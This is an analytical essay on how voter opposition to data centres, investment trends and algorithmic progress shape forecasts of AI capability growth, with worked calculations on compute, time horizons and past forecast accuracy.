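On 3 November, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 measures and reports that voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to extra zoning approvals. The measures are a poor sample of the country, but the margins were large. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of the voters rejected data centre development.

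The Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (International Business Times, *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*). Yet Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races. Both can be true, since voters can call many issues important in the same poll. The industry's campaign spending did little to help it. Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million, lost the only competitive race it entered.

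Governors may matter more than Congress. In nine states, the current or incoming governor has either paused new data centres or pledged to do so. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* puts these states' planned capacity at 159 gigawatts, more than half of it in Texas. The outgoing Republican governor of Texas had already paused state permits and new grid approvals in August, so resistance is not confined to one party. Most of the candidates promised to lift their pauses once new rules took effect, and some will need the agreement of legislatures that their opponents control.

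Some of the new rules would make building more expensive but wouldn't forbid it. In July a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. Companies that are short of computing would probably accept that cost. Delay could hurt them more, because AI chips lose value while they sit unused for lack of electricity. Delay also hurt the owners of half-built reactors.

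Rivalry with China pushes the other way. *Blue blowout*, by Sunnucks, reports President Trump's argument that the United States could lose the AI race if it doesn't build data centres. His administration has tried since July 2025 to speed up their construction. Kennedy made a similar argument, but he asked Congress for the money, whereas Trump has mostly tried to remove obstacles for companies already willing to pay. Rivalry may matter more if Congress considers a national pause.

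### How much is being built

Satellite images provide better evidence than announcements. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) dates the start of construction on each building from its foundations and steel. Developers started 11.7 gigawatts of American data centres between April and June, a record, and 8.4 gigawatts between July and September. In October they started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total so far.

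The summer dip is hard to interpret. It came before the elections but overlapped with the pauses in New York and Texas, and developers were also struggling to get electricity. In June, *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cited an estimate that half of the projects due to open during 2026 would be late, and attributed the delays to both power supply and local resistance. A few huge buildings can also distort a quarter's figures. If the three largest of October's projects had started a month earlier, the drop would have been 14 percent instead of 28.

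A lack of customers is an unlikely cause. A reader commented on Cleanview's newsletter that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion between August and October, which would be unusual for a company that expected orders to fall sharply.

Even the slower quarter was 55 percent above the same quarter of 2025. By November, developers had 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. The 2.3 gigawatts delayed by local bans would be equal to 4 percent of the capacity under construction. Opposition looks much more important in Heatmap's broader count. The $260 billion of projects cancelled by the end of September is about a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that Cleanview estimates for data centres started during the year. But a cancelled project reduces the total amount built only if the company cannot build somewhere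 else.

So far, money from customers and investors has raised the amount of computing by far more than opposition has lowered it. Opposition has moved some projects and stopped others. The elections have not had time to affect the amount of computing, because new governors take office in 2027 and most of their pledges concern projects that have yet to start. Companies decided about two years ago to build the data centres opening today, so a pause in 2027 might not noticeably reduce the computing in operation until 2029. Companies may also build abroad. Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia around the time of the vote.

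### AI and Apollo

Apollo cost about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, spread over 13 years. At their third-quarter 2026 pace, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend that much in less than five months.

Apollo also went ahead although most Americans opposed its cost, so public unease alone is a poor reason to expect AI spending to fall. But opponents of AI can press a town council to refuse a data centre, whereas opponents of Apollo could only try to influence Congress and the president. AI's funding is harder to end with a single decision, however. Nixon could end the Moon landings because the government was NASA's only customer, but thousands of companies buy AI for their own reasons and can keep buying it after someone wins a race.

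Four companies do much of the spending on the building programme, while its customers are more spread out. The shareholders of all four can lose patience at the same time. Over the past year Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. On 29 October Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in its worst day ever, even though it had just announced that revenue from its cloud business had more than doubled.

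## How demand enters a forecast of AI progress

If investors in AI lost patience, companies would stop increasing their spending on computing. Progress would then slow to the extent that it had depended on those increases.

### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Forecasters often combine the inputs to AI into one quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

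The first two factors together give training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Both better algorithms and better data raise this efficiency, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI.

The table uses assumed annual growth factors of 2.6 for spending, 1.35 for calculations per dollar and 6 for algorithmic efficiency. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the total of the logarithms.

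| Factor | Growth in a year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.6-fold | 0.96 | 31% |
| Calculations per dollar | 1.35-fold | 0.30 | 10% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 1.79 | 59% |
| Effective compute | 21-fold | 3.05 | 100% |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, the growth rate would fall to 69 percent of its current level, and the doubling time would lengthen to 3.6/0.69, or about 5.2 months. That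 is still faster than the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

The spending and hardware rates are illustrative. Together they make computing power grow 3.5-fold a year, a little less than the four- to fivefold growth in the largest training runs that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability is

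*k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is its training compute and *b* reflects the quality of its algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share the same algorithms. They got 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. With training compute held fixed, capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year instead of 0.55.

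The estimate of *k* is based on only four models in each of three generations, and the estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranged from none to 50-fold. The next table repeats the calculation for several values.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Spending's share of growth | Doubling time if spending goes flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 15.1 months |
| 3.5-fold | 38% | 5.8 months |
| 6-fold | 31% | 5.2 months |
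| 9-fold | 28% | 5.0 months |
| 50-fold | 18% | 4.4 months |

The answer hardly changes unless efficiency gains are close to the bottom of the range, and newer evidence makes that unlikely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders also overestimated how fast training compute was growing, they credited compute with gains that came from better algorithms.

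Kaplan's comparison of models shows where some of those gains came from. A language model first learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward success. That stage also uses computing power, so a forecast based only on the first stage will miss part of the improvement that spending produces.

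### When algorithms need computing power

Of the three factors, only spending measures demand directly, but the other two also depend on paying customers. Chip makers use money from sales to fund the growing amount of research needed to keep Moore's law going. AI researchers look for better algorithms by running experiments, which take a lot of computing power.

Some algorithms also help only at a large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows with model size. A developer with a small budget would have gained less from the transformer.

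Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this dependence. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* the computing power used for experiments, they assume that *A* grows at a rate proportional to

*A*¹⁻ᵝ*E*ᵏ,

where *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find and *k* is now the return on extra experiments. After a while, the percentage growth of *A* settles at *k*/*β* times the percentage growth of *E*. Efficiency can then keep rising at a steady rate only if experiments keep growing as well. If training and experiments grow together, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of computing power.

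In the worked example, if spending stayed flat, computing power would grow only through better hardware, at 1.35-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. That is 24 percent of the former rate on a logarithmic scale. On this model, algorithmic efficiency would rise about 1.5-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the doubling time would be 15 months. The table also includes a case in which half of algorithmic progress depends on experiments continuing to grow. Every projection in the table starts from 27 hours.

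| Spending | Algorithmic progress that depends on growing experiments | Doubling time | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Any share | 3.6 months | 2,700 hours |
| Flat | None | 5.2 months | 640 hours |
| Flat | Half | 7.8 months | 230 hours |
| Flat | All | 15 months | 81 hours |

The effect of losing demand therefore depends mainly on how algorithmic progress happens, and the evidence on that is weak. Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute, by about 37 percent for each doubling. This supports one part of their model but provides little evidence on whether researchers could find better algorithms without more experiments.

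Researchers' own work must also contribute to progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add it to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff was growing 1.6-fold a year. With those estimates and the hardware and spending rates above, the doubling time under flat spending would be about 10 months if the staff kept growing. But a company with a frozen budget would probably stop hiring, which would raise the doubling time back above 15 months.

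The computing power used in experiments also explains how Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call computing power "perhaps the most important resource". Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training runs take only about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI uses for research and development. A laboratory could therefore spend several times as much on experiments while keeping its training runs the same size. Any resulting progress would be counted as entirely algorithmic, even though the extra spending had paid for it.

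If companies stopped increasing their chip purchases, the change would also take time to affect AI laboratories. Suppose that chips last five years, and that companies bought 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in the past five years. They now have 31 units. If they keep buying 16 a year, they will have 46 next year, 60 the year after and 80 after four years, when the total stops growing. The stock of chips would grow 2.6-fold even if the chips themselves did not improve. Progress would slow gradually, and someone watching only the models could take several years to notice that demand had changed.

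### Forecasts that include investment

Many forecasts extend a trend without accounting for who will pay for it to continue. Ho and colleagues did this openly when they projected a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, and they named slower growth in computing as one reason they could be wrong.

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined electricity, chip production, data and the delays in moving data between chips, and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be technically feasible by 2030. That is at least 2,000 times as many operations as most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. Developers will train models that large only if they expect a better return than from more experiments or reinforcement learning.

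Whitfill and colleagues instead ran their model on OpenAI's own projection of its computing spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that can do a month-long task with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing kept growing at its old rate. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because AI would reach the easier ones before the slowdown began. If extra training compute also brings diminishing returns, as their data weakly suggest, the delays are longer still.

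Those dates are already out of date, because the forecast started from the seven-month doubling time and progress has since been faster. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that length in the second half of 2027 if each doubling took 3.6 months, and in early 2030 even if each took 15 months. The comparison is rough because METR's latest tasks are harder than its older ones, but the later start of the slowdown matters less if models improve faster before it.

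Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, calculates how much to invest by comparing the cost of chips and research with the extra output that automation would bring. Expected returns therefore raise current spending, as expected market growth did for drug companies. This treats demand better than a fixed budget does, but it assumes investors have more foresight than they do.

Real investors rely on rougher signals. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street closely studies METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the boom is ending. The measurements are noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. A few disappointing results could lead investors to cut spending, which would cause the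 slowdown they feared.

Spending growth will slow at some point even if investors stay confident. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest at least $720 billion in 2026, about 1.8 times what they invested in 2025. If their investment instead grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach $12.7 trillion in 2029, or roughly two fifths of annual US economic output. Spending on developing models can grow faster than total investment for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

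### Good enough, or new uses

The argument that AI could plateau as airliners did starts with weak demand for improvements. An office that already has an adequate AI assistant may pay little for a better one, just as airlines would not pay for a slightly faster jet.

Test scores seem to matter less to customers than to forecasters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed reliably also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that AI has improved as fast as its supporters predicted, but asks why growth, job losses and daily life have changed so little. Buyers have no reason to pay for a higher score if they cannot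 turn it into useful work.

However, this is evidence of unmet demand as much as of a coming plateau, because customers whose AI fails on messy work are not satisfied. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate as it works and has a 50 percent chance of finishing a 27-hour task. It would then have an 80 percent chance of finishing a task of about nine hours, but a 99 percent chance only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. A business that needs 99 percent reliability would still gain from many more doublings.

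A faster airliner also cost more to run on every trip, whereas better algorithms keep making a given level of AI capability cheaper. As existing capabilities get cheaper, people can buy more of them, and some will find uses that nobody planned. Cegłowski's forecast for computing did not account for this effect.

New uses may still arrive too late for the investors counting on them, as language processing did after Intel's 2001 forecast. AI developers have large commitments to meet within a few years, so a long wait for the next profitable use could interrupt their spending.

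### Restrictions and rivals

Side effects could lead to laws that limit AI, as sonic booms led to laws that limited supersonic flight. Opponents of data centres have not yet prevented a rapid increase in computing. Developers now propose a different kind of restraint because they worry about losing control of AI that helps build its own successors. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

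Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The objection is fair, but the company also disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, and a false statement to them could have legal consequences.

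A single six-week delay pushes later milestones back by about six weeks but doesn't change the growth rate. Repeated delays could lower it. If a laboratory produced a new model every six months and needed each one to build the next, a 75-day wait before each new model would lengthen the cycle to about eight and a half months and the doubling time from 3.6 months to 5.1. That slowdown is almost as large as the one flat spending causes in the simplest calculation. It is an upper estimate, because researchers could do other useful work while they waited.

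Governments could also limit training compute, which Barnett (2025) describes as a central lever for controlling AI. Such a limit would weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, then after three years a developer could achieve with 10²⁶ operations what once took 216 times as many. If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, a limit that also covered the compute used for them would last longer.

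Rivalry works against all of these restrictions. Any company that slows down alone risks losing customers, and American officials worry about losing to China. Rivalry also drove Apollo, but private companies can respond to it without a vote in Congress.

That fear may exaggerate how much ground a developer would lose by holding back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. If the leaders slowed down, their followers would have less to copy. A laboratory that gives up half its computing power also falls back by less than three months when effective compute grows 21-fold a year, or somewhat more if its experiments suffer.

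These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese developers might find more improvements of their own if they had to. But companies and governments act on what they believe about their rivals, as Kennedy did. If they believe a slowdown would give China the lead, they may keep investing whether or not they are right. An agreement between the two countries could quickly remove that motive.

### Abrupt ends and automated research

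The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that a long run of improvement from larger models is little help in predicting when the improvement will stop. The unexpected stall in processor clock speeds and the frequency of plateaus in the AI Impacts sample both support this argument.

AI's recent history also shows that progress can continue after one source of it runs out. OpenAI's models improved greatly while their ability to predict text barely changed, because developers had turned to reinforcement learning. Chip makers had made a similar change when they went from raising clock speeds to adding processors. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs could have announced a plateau just as capability was rising faster. But reinforcement learning may also run into limits, and nobody can be sure that another method will be ready.

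Unlike airliners and the other older technologies, which could not do their own research, AI already contributes a lot to building new AI. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August, and takes some part in more than 90 percent.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of the effect. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found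 most informative, and much of it allowed more than one interpretation.

If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work it leads but did not speed up the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI help with the remaining tasks could explain the difference between the two sets of figures. Money could also explain it, since Anthropic's revenue and its purchases of computing power rose steeply over the same period.

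If spending stopped growing, research labour would have to grow about 11-fold a year to keep time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, according to Whitfill and colleagues' model with their estimates for OpenAI and the inputs used above. Hiring people could not achieve that growth. Automating research conceivably could, because better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, but those AI researchers would compete with experiments for the chips.

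The main disagreement about a future without growing demand is whether computing power or labour limits AI research. If computing power does, AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and investors will still influence the pace of progress. If labour does, AI could keep accelerating on the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that bottlenecks are too weak to prevent rapid acceleration, but points out that few people have studied how hard it would be to develop the other technologies that such AI is supposed to bring. For example, an AI that quickly improves its own algorithms would still have to build and test a fusion reactor.

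### How recent forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

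| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
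| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Forecasters therefore underestimated both what AI could do and what customers would pay for it. The nuclear planners of the early 1970s, by contrast, overestimated demand. Anyone who had lowered a technical forecast of AI in 2025 because they expected buyers to lose interest soon would have made it less accurate.

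The errors are less independent than they look in the table, because many of them follow from a change in the trend during 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capability index to April of that year. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old and new rates. Revenue then rose partly because the models were better than expected, so the same surprise affected forecasts of both capabilities and revenue.

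Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent; the actual figure was 40.7 percent. The median was too low for a test of simple computer tasks (60 percent, against an actual 72.6) and for a cybersecurity test (62 percent, against 82). Those forecasters were looking only a year ahead, so a wrong growth rate had less time to affect their accuracy.

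Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on total output and employment. Todd's revenue forecast may turn out too high. He expected the leading developers to reach a combined revenue rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, more than double what OpenAI and Anthropic had reached in July.
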